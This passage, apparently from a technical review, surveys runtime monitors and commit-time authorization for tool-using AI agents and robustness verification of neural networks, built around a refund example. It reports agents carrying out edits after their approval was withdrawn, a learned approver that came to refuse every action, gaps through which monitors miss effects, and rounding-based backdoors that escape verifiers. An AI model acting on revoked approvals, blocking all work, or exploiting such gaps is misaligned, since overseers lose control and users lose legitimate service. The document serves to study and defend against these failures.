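In MemTX, a separate gate blocks irreversible actions while a tentative note outside the task's starting set of records is still pending. For tasks with outside effects, a stronger version also requires at least one note that has passed all the checks for such tasks. If the shop later withdraws a note, MemTX invalidates everything derived from it and compensates reversible actions. If the agent has already paid a refund, MemTX can only record it as a leaked effect.

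Li and colleagues checked these rules by searching 5,530,160 states of a small configuration with four notes and three simultaneous transactions, and found no violations. The search ran on the program itself rather than a separate model, but it does not cover larger configurations.

The main experiment had 60 cases that tempt an agent into a mistake and 30 harmless ones. Across five language models, MemTX handled between 75.6% and 95.6% of the cases correctly. It ranked first among nine methods on four of the models. On the fifth, GPT-5.5, a version of Cordon with an added revocation feature scored 77.8% against MemTX's 75.6%, a difference too small to be significant. In 24 further refund episodes, MemTX was the only method that caused no harm with any model.

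In the same experiment, the plain version of Cordon handled 57.8% to 66.7% of cases. Cordon protects actions and files, but these cases mainly test memory. Each team designed its test around the failures its own system addresses, so the two sets of results do not show which system would better protect a given shop.

MemTX failed every case in which an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring the source and then acted on the summary. Every other method also failed all of these cases, because there was no declared source to check. In other failures, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated note, but the agent tried again. The new attempt started from records that already included the newer note, so MemTX no longer treated the old one as late.

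The strong gate also has a gap, because it accepts any approved note, even one unrelated to the refund. The main experiment used only the weaker gate.

### Effects that no monitor can hold or undo

The shop's options vary with the effect.

| Effect | Can a monitor hold it back? | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a local file | Yes | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Refund | Yes, until the request leaves the shop | Sometimes, by cancelling early or charging the customer again |
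| Email confirming the refund | Yes | No, only correct it in a second email |
| Question whose answer the agent needs | Only by stopping the task | No |
| Purchase at a price valid for one minute | For less than a minute | Only if the seller agrees |

Another limit that Ligatti and colleagues identified is that an action's effect may change if the monitor delays it, as the purchase illustrates. A monitor also cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it lacks.

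The shop may be able to cancel the refund today but not after it settles. MemTX cannot represent this change because it permanently labels each tool as reversible or irreversible. Cordon can detect the moment of release, but only for tools whose effects it can observe. For other tools, it either blocks the call or records that the call crossed its boundary.

### A certificate for each execution

All these defences fail if an agent can reach the payment provider by another route. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to make this risk explicit. In their design, a planner proposes an action and a gateway allows or denies it under a contract that states who may do what and until when. Only one component, the effector, holds the credentials to carry out actions. A recorder signs every event and links it to the previous one in a hash chain. A validator then checks the record, and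 the system issues a certificate if it passes.

The design has five guarantees:

- **Authorization:** no effect happens without valid permission under the contract.
- **Path compliance:** every effect stays within the scope the gateway allowed.
- **No effect after denial:** a denied action leaves no lasting change.
- **History integrity:** the record is an unaltered account of what happened.
- **Replayability:** replaying the run with its recorded inputs produces the same result and the same changes.

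Rhodes and Kang derive an upper bound on the probability that an attacker gets a run past the validator even though it breaks one of these guarantees:

P ≤ negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first term covers forged signatures and hash collisions, and it shrinks rapidly as the security parameter λ grows. The term ε_tc is the probability that an effect is missing from the record, ε_dep is the probability that a decision used an input nobody declared or captured, and ε_clock is the probability that the recorder's clock runs backwards.

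The last three terms account for most of the practical risk because stronger cryptography does not reduce them. If each were one in a thousand, the bound could never fall below 0.3%, no matter how long the keys were. These terms depend on how the shop runs its systems, and the study does not estimate them for any real deployment.

Each term corresponds to an ordinary mistake. An employee might refund order 42 on the provider's website, or an old script might still have the payment key, so money could leave without an entry in the record. The agent might read the return policy from a web page that nobody saved, so a replay could reach a different result. If the recorder's clock jumps back an hour, a refund at 18:30 could appear to meet an 18:00 deadline.

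The design reduces ε_tc by requiring a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before the effector acts. Every effect within the boundary then has an entry in the record, provided that no other component has the credentials. However, an entry may have no corresponding effect. If the effector crashes after the acknowledgement but before the payment, the record contains a refund that was never paid.

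The bound also assumes that the gateway's and recorder's signing keys are safe, so it doesn't account for their theft. A certificate shows only that a run followed its contract, so if the contract permits harmful refunds, the certificates for those refunds will still be valid.

Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore, the company behind the design. They published it as a preprint and tested a prototype on a single machine. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution, which was 65.9% of the original time for a very short task but 4.4% for a batch of 50 parallel ones. The validator rejected every altered record and gateway bypass they injected, in 10,000 trials of each. As they acknowledge, these attacks fail by construction, so the trials confirm that the checks work but do not measure the three risk terms.

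### How often monitors block legitimate actions

Operators will soon switch off a monitor that blocks too many legitimate refunds. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such wrongful blocking in *VIGIL*, a system that converts the written instructions for an agent's tools into formal rules. Before each tool call, VIGIL checks whether the call would break a rule, given everything the agent has done so far. For example, it can require an agent to validate a motion estimate before using it to locate moving objects for a self-driving car.

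On 152 labelled agent runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of the harmless runs.

These figures would look worse in a shop where violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 refund requests break the rules and VIGIL wrongly blocks 5% of the others. It would stop about 10 forbidden refunds and 50 legitimate ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes.

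*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports over-blocking rates for two other approaches. A model that had the policy in its prompt refused about 9% of legitimate requests and still made forbidden calls in 13% to 15% of the threatening cases. A separately trained guard wrongly refused 7.5% of requests in settings like those it was trained on and 5.9% in new ones. Because that guard is a learned component, its error rates are measured averages, not guarantees.

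Wrongful rejection rates can be lower when permitted and forbidden actions are clearly separated. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports no wrongful rejections in 1,000 simulated trials, but it attributes this to the simulation's clear separation and predicts errors in real use.

The wording of a rule also affects how many safe actions a monitor blocks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested database guards against 1,600 harmless changes made while an action was waiting. A guard that reacted to any change blocked the action every time. One that reacted only to changes in the relevant record blocked it 80% of the time, and one that checked the specific facts the action depended on never blocked it. All three guards prevented every unsafe write that the declared rules covered.

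Blocking can even help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on tool calls could raise task success on a benchmark, because they stopped agents from corrupting data they needed for the rest of the task.

### When the rules leave something out

Critics object that a monitor enforces only its rules, which may differ from what its operator wants. The guard that blocked no harmless changes had this limitation. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that its rules did not mention, and it blocked none of them.

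Writing complete rules is difficult even for simple aims. A ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if it covers every way of sending one, and Schneider warned that some of these may be buried deep in the system. VIGIL, for instance, monitors tool calls but not what happens inside a script that a tool runs.

Sometimes the facts needed to apply a rule are not visible. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), five models given 60 risky tasks of this kind broke the rules in 90% to 98% of them. A better rule alone cannot solve this, because a monitor must treat a harmful run and a harmless one the same way if they look identical to it, and will get one of them wrong.

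Defenders reply that a monitor can limit the damage without defining a good decision. The shop can require that a refund go to the original card, happen only once and not exceed what the customer paid, and it can check all three against its own database instead of relying on what the agent reports. It can also make the rules stricter than necessary and send doubtful cases to an employee. Schneider's analysis supports this, since a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces every weaker rule it implies, although the strictest rule would block everything.

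The reply is convincing for errors in the amount or the recipient, but weaker for errors of judgement. If a customer falsely claims to have returned the goods and the agent accepts the claim, a single refund of 240 euros to the original card satisfies all three rules.

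## How can the executed action be held to the decision that was approved?

Suppose a manager approves a refund of 240 euros for order 42 at 14:00, and the agent sends the payment request at 14:05. These five minutes are the check-to-use gap. At 14:02 the manager may learn that the customer has disputed the charge with the bank, and withdraw the approval. The agent may rebuild the request from its notes and write 420 instead of 240. It may also use the approval twice because the reply to its first request was lost. A check at 14:00 would have passed in all of these cases, because the approval was genuine.

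### Making the check and the action one step

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, describes the problem with a model of states and steps. Some steps are the agent's actions, and others are outside changes that the approval system cannot prevent or delay. In what he calls a split system, deciding on an action and executing it are separate steps, so an outside change can come between them. A system has an atomic decision boundary if a single indivisible step does both:

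F(s, a) = (d, s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the proposed action, d is the decision and s′ is the resulting state. The decision can be to allow the action, refuse it or escalate it to a supervisor, and the action takes effect only if the decision is "allow". An atomic system, unlike a split one, has no intermediate state in which something else could happen. The formula alone does not show this difference, because a split system also ends up with a decision and a new state.

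In Fernandez's counterexample, an agent asks to write to an unlocked file, and the system records "allow". Another agent then locks the file, but the system still executes the write because it acts on the recorded decision. Similarly, the shop would pay the refund at 14:05 based on an approval that the manager withdrew at 14:02.

A more detailed policy would not help, since the policy gave the right answer for the state it was given. Checking again just before the payment shortens the delay, but the manager can still withdraw the approval between the second check and the payment. Fernandez proves that every split system has a run that ends in a forbidden action. He assumes that outside changes can happen at any moment and that the check cannot predict them. The proof also needs an action that is permitted now and that an outside change can make forbidden. His written assumptions leave a small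 gap because they allow the permitted action and the one that becomes forbidden to be different, but refunds clearly meet the stronger condition that they be the same.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful for judging repairs. One repair that works is a lock that prevents anyone from withdrawing the approval between the check and the payment. Another is a database transaction that contains both the check and the change. A transaction that contains only the change is not enough, because even if the database records the refund correctly, the approval could have been withdrawn after a separate policy service gave it.

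Fernandez uses this test to classify several widely used authorization tools, including Open Policy Agent and Amazon's AWS IAM, as split, because they return a decision for another program to act on. The only fully atomic system in his comparison is his own Agent Control Protocol. He does not argue against split systems, which may be good enough where the relevant facts rarely change.

Human approval has the same problem. If the agent escalates the refund and a supervisor approves it an hour later, the order may have changed in that hour, or may change between the approval and the payment. The system therefore has to re-evaluate the request in the same step that executes it.

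### Using an approval only once

A common protection against reusing an approval is a single-use token, a signed permission that a system accepts only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) shows why this is not enough. In its example, a user confirms a transfer of 500 dollars. The agent receives a token and makes the transfer, but the reply gets lost, so it asks for permission again. If the system tracks only which tokens have been used, it issues a new one for the same confirmation, and the agent transfers another 500 dollars without using either token twice.

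Their system, CapLease, instead keeps a permanent record for each combination of an action and a confirmation. The record includes the number of times the agent may carry out the action, usually once. A repeated request returns the existing record. The action's identity covers the user, the operation, all its details and its target, so the software must recognise "240 euros" and "24,000 cents" as the same amount. Each confirmation has its own identifier, so two deliberate refunds of 20 euros on one order stay separate.

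Each permitted use goes through three states:

issued → prepared → committed

Before contacting the payment provider, the executing program changes the state from "issued" to "prepared" in one indivisible step, so only one of several simultaneous attempts can succeed. A withdrawal goes through the same ledger and works only while the state is "issued". For order 42, no single transaction covers both the shop's records and the provider's, so the outcome depends on which change is recorded first in the shop's ledger. If it is the manager's withdrawal, the payment cannot start. If it is the change to "prepared", the payment goes ahead, even if the money has not yet left.

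For an approval that permits b uses, Xu and colleagues prove that

effects ≤ admitted attempts ≤ issued permissions ≤ b

The first inequality also requires the provider to recognise repeated requests by an idempotency key, as in recovery after a crash. If the provider does not, CapLease guarantees only that the shop starts the refund once.

In 10,152 test runs with three model families, agents often repeated an equivalent call when the outcome was unclear. A comparison system without CapLease's signed permissions gave the same protection by keeping the same records on a server, so the protection comes from the records rather than the signed permissions. It also depends on each decision having only one confirmation identifier. If the shop shows the manager the same approval request twice under different identifiers, one decision counts as two approvals.

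*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a commercial design in which the executing program accepts only a signed approval containing a hash of the exact action, so the approval is invalid if the amount changes. In the company's own test on one machine, 64 parallel workers sent a million duplicate requests and none led to a second execution. But Faramesh identifies duplicates by the action's hash alone, so it has the same weakness as an idempotency key based on a request's contents.

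### Five conditions at the commit point

A live, unused approval may rest on facts that have since changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, which requires a complete five-part justification for the exact effect at the commit point.

| Part | Requirement | Example for order 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is live and names the exact effect | The manager has not withdrawn the approval for 240 euros |
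| Premises | The facts behind the approval are current | The order is still the version the manager saw |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps are complete | The warehouse has confirmed the return |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | The order, amount and card are the same |
| Eligibility | The chosen path is still open | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

A policy can leave out premises, dependencies or eligibility where they don't apply, but it must always include the grant and the binding. The information comes from the source responsible for it, such as the approval service or the order database, and the agent cannot supply or alter it. The sink, the component that makes the effect permanent, performs the check in the same indivisible step as the effect.

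An action needs only one complete justification. If the manager withdraws approval for the refund but a colleague has separately approved it, the payment can still go out. This flexibility creates a new risk that a careless check will combine parts of two justifications.

Santos-Grueiro's example is a support ticket that moves from version 7 to version 8.

| | Is the approval live? | Ticket version it was based on | Is that version current? |
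|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No, withdrawn | 8 | Yes |

Neither approval authorizes a change to the ticket. But a program that checks separately for a live approval and a current version finds them in different rows and allows the change, using only genuine, up-to-date information.

In a shop, version 8 might add that the returned item is damaged. The first manager approved the refund without knowing this. The second knew about the damage when she approved it, but then changed her mind. If the two approvals were combined, the shop would pay a refund that no manager who knows about the damage still supports.

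The error lies in the order of two logical quantifiers. The faulty check requires that for every part there is some justification in which that part holds:

∀ part ∃ J: the part holds in J

Commit-time authorization requires a single justification in which every part holds:

∃ J ∀ part: the part holds in J

To enforce this, each piece of information includes the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and the check rejects any mixture.

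Santos-Grueiro's program CommitGate collects this information and selects a complete justification. The facts can change between CommitGate's check and the request's arrival at the sink, so the sink has to check again. If approvals are stored in a different service from the data the action changes, the approval service can issue a reservation, a short-lived permission that covers one exact effect and that the sink accepts only once.

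A reservation reopens the gap until it expires. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at time 10 that expired at time 12. The approval was withdrawn at time 11, but the sink still accepted the reservation until time 12. For withdrawals to take effect immediately, the shop needs either a way to cancel reservations or a commit that both services coordinate. For order 42, the payment provider would also have to support reservations. If it does not, the last reliable check is in the shop's own system, before it sends the request to the provider.

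### What the proofs establish

Santos-Grueiro checked a model of the design in Lean, a proof assistant. The proofs show that CommitGate's selection rule never returns a mixture of justifications, that every effect passing through the sink has a complete justification at that moment, and that a reservation works only once and only for the effect it names. If the policy requires a premise, every accepted justification contains a live approval for the current version.

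These results require that all protected effects go through the sink, that the check and the effect happen as one indivisible step, and that the policy lists every relevant fact. The services that supply the information must be honest and never reuse an identifier, and nobody must be able to forge their signatures. The result about current versions also assumes that a version number never returns to an earlier value.

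Lean did not check that the Python programs match the model, and the model does not cover crash recovery or policy changes. The result about current versions also does not apply to the two prototypes that connect separate services. In one of them, for example, the premise refers to the version the agent observed, but the proof requires the version recorded with the approval.

### Failures in real products

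Seventeen published security advisories describe cases in which the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code, or the general-purpose agent OpenClaw, executed something an approval did not cover. The vendors have fixed all of these faults. In 12 of the advisories, nothing changed after the approval. For example, Cursor showed users a command but hid its arguments, and Claude Code could install the latest version of a plugin when the user had approved a specific earlier one. In the other five, a relevant fact changed after the approval, but the product still treated the approval as valid. For example, OpenClaw would still run an approved script after someone had rewritten it.

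Closing the time gap would not have fixed the 12 mismatches, because preventing them requires comparing the exact action with the approval. The advisories show that both kinds of failure occur in practice, but not how often, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw. None of the 17 involves a mixture of two approvals, which has appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed.

### Whether agents notice that an approval has gone

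An agent that noticed the change could stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that involved editing stored data. The instructions allowed an edit only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through a task, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many of 36 unprotected runs ended with a completed task and an unauthorized effect.

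| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's figures are incomplete because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests.

The first column overstates how careless the models were. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, its ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change, but GPT still went ahead in 8 and Gemma in 13.

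The status tool helped only when a model used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. Notices worked better but could come too late. In 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could arrive.

LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, can pause an action until a person approves it, but then executes it without checking again whether the facts still hold. In 23 runs where something changed during this pause, LangChain applied 28 unauthorized changes. In matching runs, CommitGate blocked all 28. A more careful model could not have prevented LangChain's unauthorized changes, because the model had no turn between the change in circumstances and the execution.

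Agents can also invalidate their own approvals. All five models sent two changes to the same ticket in one message, and both were approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval. LangChain applied both every time, while the protected version rejected the second.

Ordinary measures of success miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. When the approval ended just before the first change, four of the models still made the unauthorized change in every run. The official scoring program gave them full scores because it checks only the final database.

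An agent can sometimes continue its task after an action is refused. In a test on software repairs, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish code after the release owner had silently withdrawn permission. The protected system refused all 12 attempts. In 11 of these runs, the agent then published to a separate test environment, for which it had valid approval. The instructions had named this alternative, so the result does not show that agents would find one themselves.

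### The cost of checking at the last moment

CommitGate's approval check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program that enforced the same policy and used the same reservations. The complete path took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The difference is therefore the time added by CommitGate's general format, not by having a check at all.

Conflicts between agents can be a bigger problem than the delay. When 16 workers tried to change the same item at once, only one succeeded, because its change gave the item a new version and invalidated the other 15 requests. When they worked on different items and had enough time, all of them succeeded. A shop where several agents often work on the same order would need many new approvals.

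### Perfect on one test, 25% failures on another

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) presents a similar design called BSC-R. On approval, BSC-R uses a secret key to create a single-use code from the exact action and the facts that justify it, such as the user's authority and the current policy. Just before execution, the sink rebuilds this information from the current state and rejects the action if the code no longer matches.

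Shu tested BSC-R on 10,302 actions that agents had proposed in AgentDojo, a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. A separate program changed the circumstances of most of these actions between approval and execution. BSC-R carried out none of the 4,403 actions that had become invalid and all 5,899 that were still valid. A version that protected only the action let through 60.5% of the invalid ones, and one that protected only the surrounding facts let through 39.0%.

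BSC-R carried out invalid effects in 25% of 2,560 attacks from the test suite of CONTINUITY, a competing system by Zheng and Yang. In Shu's own test, every change that made an action invalid concerned something BSC-R includes in its code, so BSC-R could detect all of them. The CONTINUITY suite also contains attacks on facts BSC-R does not record, such as where data came from, who signed an intermediate step, or whether an effect took a different route, so the code still matched in those cases. BSC-R blocked every attack on a recorded fact and allowed all 700 harmless actions in the suite.

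CONTINUITY blocked every attack in its own suite, but when Santos-Grueiro ran it, it applied an approval based on version 7 of a ticket to version 8. Shu tested an imitation of Santos-Grueiro's design, and it failed in 44.5% of the attacks. Santos-Grueiro objects that the imitation had a different policy and sink. Each design does well on the facts its developer chose to include, so these percentages reflect the overlap between a design and a test more than general safety.

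BSC-R originally included a model trained to decide which actions to approve. In all 12 training runs, the model ended up refusing everything. This stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 35% of its tasks. Shu reports the collapse without giving a cause. A training objective that penalised harmful approvals more than lost work could produce this behaviour, but none of the published experiments tests that explanation. The success rate of attacks could not have revealed the problem, because refusing everything reduces that rate to zero.

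Without the learned component, agents performed exactly as they did with no protection. They completed 80.6% of tasks, and 1.6% of attacks succeeded. BSC-R blocks only actions whose circumstances have changed since approval, so it let the successful attacks through. Creating and checking a code took a median of 87 microseconds, but 21.1 milliseconds in a later test that also stored a lasting record of used approvals.

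### A proposal for execution finality

*Execution Finality for Agentic AI* (Das, 2026) proposes a related architecture. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is an individual proposal by an independent author, not a standard, and its intended status is only informational. Like any Internet-Draft, it lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. The IETF's page for a related draft, *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026), lists no publication stream or responsible area director.

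In the proposal, an action has no effect until it reaches a component called the Finality Sink. For order 42, this component would read the amount and recipient from the outgoing payment request itself, not from an earlier description of it, and compare them with two separately produced records of what the manager approved. It would also check whether the approval is still current and unused. If anything is missing or different, it would block the payment.

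Das recommends, but does not require, combining the final check and the effect in one indivisible step for important actions. An implementation without that step would still be a split system by Fernandez's definition. The draft contains no measurements or proofs. It lists 43 related patent applications, which could affect anyone who wants to implement it.

### Facts and routes outside the check

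All of these designs, like any runtime monitor, protect only the facts specified in their policies. Santos-Grueiro's Lean model includes a counterexample in which an incomplete policy lets the sink carry out a forbidden effect even though the check and the effect happen in one step.

Adding every available fact creates the opposite problem, as with the database guard that blocked an action after any harmless change. Similarly, an early version of BSC-R treated an approval as different whenever another program regenerated its internal identifier, even if the permission was the same.

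The check also misses effects that occur by another route, such as store credit issued by a separate program. Das tells implementers to close such routes or control them equivalently. Information is harder to contain, because an agent may send a customer's address to a courier while preparing an action that the sink later rejects.

If the approver is itself a model, a slight difference in the customer's wording might turn a refusal into an approval, which the sink would then enforce exactly.

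## What can be proved about the stability of a neural network's decision?

A neural network is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. If a network approves the refund for order 42, a proof can show that five servers stored the approval unaltered and that the payment matched it. Such a proof does not show that the approval was right, or that the network would have decided the same way if the order had cost one euro more.

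Anyone who reads a written rule, such as a 30-day return period, can see where the decision changes. A neural network's rule is encoded in thousands or billions of numbers, and reading them does not show where the decision changes. In some cases, though, a program can prove that the decision is the same for every input near a particular one.

### Local robustness

Suppose the shop has a small network that receives a few numbers about each request, such as the amount and the days since purchase. It computes one score for "refund" and one for "reject", and the higher score wins. The network N is locally robust at an input x if

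∀x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x)

‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between two inputs, ε is the largest distance considered, and argmax gives the decision with the highest score. If only the amount varies and ε is 5 euros, a network that is robust at order 42 makes the same decision for every amount from 235 to 245 euros.

The programs that search for such proofs, called verifiers, usually work with the margin, which is the score of the chosen decision minus the score of the alternative. The decision is stable as long as the margin stays above zero.

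The definition does not require decisions to be correct, so a network that approves every refund is robust at every input and every distance. Robustness can even be undesirable, because a shop with a 30-day return period needs different decisions on day 30 and day 31. Any network that approves some requests and rejects others has inputs close to the boundary, and no correct proof of robustness can cover them. Robustness is also local, so a proof for order 42 applies to order 43 only if order 43 lies in the same small region.

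### A proof for two neurons

Let x be a single input between 0 and 2, and let the margin of "refund" over "reject" be

m(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + 0.1

ReLU, a building block of many networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. Testing a thousand values of x would leave the values between them untested, so a verifier has to analyze the whole range at once.

Interval bound propagation calculates a lower and an upper bound at each step of the calculation. ReLU(x) is between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9, which doesn't prove that the decision stays the same because it is negative.

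The true minimum is 0.1. The bound is too low because it combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x = 0, with ReLU(x − 1) = 1, which requires x = 2. Splitting the range at x = 1 rules out this combination:

- For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is at least 0 and ReLU(x − 1) is exactly 0, so m is at least 0.1.
- For x from 1 to 2, ReLU(x) is at least 1 and ReLU(x − 1) is at most 1, so m is again at least 0.1.

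The margin is positive in both halves, which completes the proof. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier computes a bound and, if the result is inconclusive, splits the problem and repeats this on each part. If it finds an input with a negative margin, it reports that input as a counterexample.

Tighter bounds need fewer splits. Linear bound propagation carries a formula in x through the network instead of two numbers. On this range ReLU(x) equals x, and ReLU(x − 1) never rises above x/2, the straight line between its values at the two ends. Therefore

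m(x) ≥ x − x/2 + 0.1 = x/2 + 0.1 ≥ 0.1

and the proof needs no split at all.

In larger networks even linear bounds become loose, because each layer adds its own error. A neuron whose input can be either positive or negative within the region, like ReLU(x − 1) here, has two cases to check, so 30 such neurons give about a billion combinations. Larger networks and larger values of ε increase the number of these neurons. Good bounds rule out most combinations without checking each one, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular networks and properties, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

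### How far verifiers reach

An annual competition tests these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools from 11 teams. The previous year's competition had 8 teams, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

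The 2026 main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 questions (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

Some of the older questions have become easy. One set concerns 45 networks of 300 neurons each that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. The first attempts to answer these questions took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

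The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved the property in all 18 questions about the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these questions allowed changes to only a single pixel. It settled only 123 of 200 questions about two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than ReLU networks do, and that question set also excluded questions that a simple method could prove.

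Training a network to be robust makes proofs easier but lowers its accuracy. One network in the competition classifies 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but its answer is both correct and provably stable for only 66.0% when every pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its range. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Even on networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question.

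Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that counted as wrong, which includes answers with missing or invalid counterexamples. The winner had one such answer, nnenum had 58 and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate had 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer. When tools disagree, a tool that claims a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it. If no tool finds such an input, a false proof earns full points. On the vision transformers, for example, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 questions, far more than any other tool. The claim may be correct, but this set was unlikely to expose an error because its designers had excluded most cases with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong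 answers on other sets.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions without a recorded error. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. Users have to trust the verifier itself, unlike when AI writes proofs that an independent checker then examines. The organisers eventually want tools to output checkable proofs but do not yet require it.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

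Most verifiers prove statements about exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds the result of every operation. In the common 32-bit format, the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. If it subtracts first, or uses 64-bit numbers, the result is 1. The order of additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the computer processes together.

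Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like this as hidden switches in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added neurons that change the network's answers when the sum has a particular value. One version was right on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, on a graphics processor, was right on 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together.

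Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups on these networks. Every set-up missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the best-hidden of the three that depend on the order of additions. That best-hidden backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, although it could in others. More exact arithmetic inside the verifier would not help, because the proof would still describe a function that the computer does not execute. A verifier can cover the deployed network if it uses that network's precision and order of operations, but only if the order never varies.

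These networks were deliberately sabotaged. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much rounding matters for ordinary ones. He tested a certifier with a machine-checked correctness proof. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the margin can change as the input changes, and issues a certificate if

m(x) > L · ε

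On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found inputs that refuted certificates, but only when ε was about 0.000002 or less. His search found none at the standard values, between 0.141 and 0.3.

He then added a large constant to one layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but the large intermediate values magnify the rounding errors about a million times. The altered model still recognised 98.33% of the digits. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and Murray refuted 24 of these certificates. For a classifier of colour photographs altered in the same way, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. More of the certificates may be false, because the search was not exhaustive.

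A company can therefore put some trust in a real-number proof about a network it trained itself, but much less in one about a network from an unknown supplier. Murray's remedy is to require the margin to exceed L · ε plus a proven limit on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the region. His new certifier rejected every certificate he had refuted, and it rejected few valid ones except on the colour photographs. He wrote the machine-checked theory with help from generative AI and audited the definitions, axioms and main theorems himself. The certifier he ran is a separate Python program with no machine-checked proof.

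Another approach is to verify the network's program code directly, including how it rounds numbers. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, none with more than 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of them, a wrong verdict on 3% and no verdict on the rest. Some of the errors such tools should find are tiny. For example, SoftSign, a function used in some networks, should never decrease as its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for 15 and slightly less for an input slightly above 15.

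### Why retraining voids a certificate

A robustness proof applies to one function with fixed parameters. Quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer bits to save memory, produces a different function. Suppose the two-neuron network is stored in a format that allows only multiples of 0.25. The factors 1 and −1 stay the same, but the constant 0.1 becomes 0. The margin at x = 0 is then 0, so "refund" and "reject" tie and the proof no longer holds.

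Retraining can also change a decision. If it lowers the constant from 0.1 to −0.05, the network rejects the request at x = 0, even though every margin has moved by only 0.15. A test on typical requests might not reveal the change.

The certificate can still apply after an update if someone proves a limit on how much the new network differs from the old one. For example, if no margin in the region changes by more than 0.05, a margin that was at least 0.1 is still at least 0.05. Some tools, including NNV, can also verify a network in advance for a range of parameter values. Without either method, a shop that retrains its network every week has to rerun the verifier each time. The old certificate still holds for the old network, so it still supports a refund that the old network approved.

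### Why language models are harder

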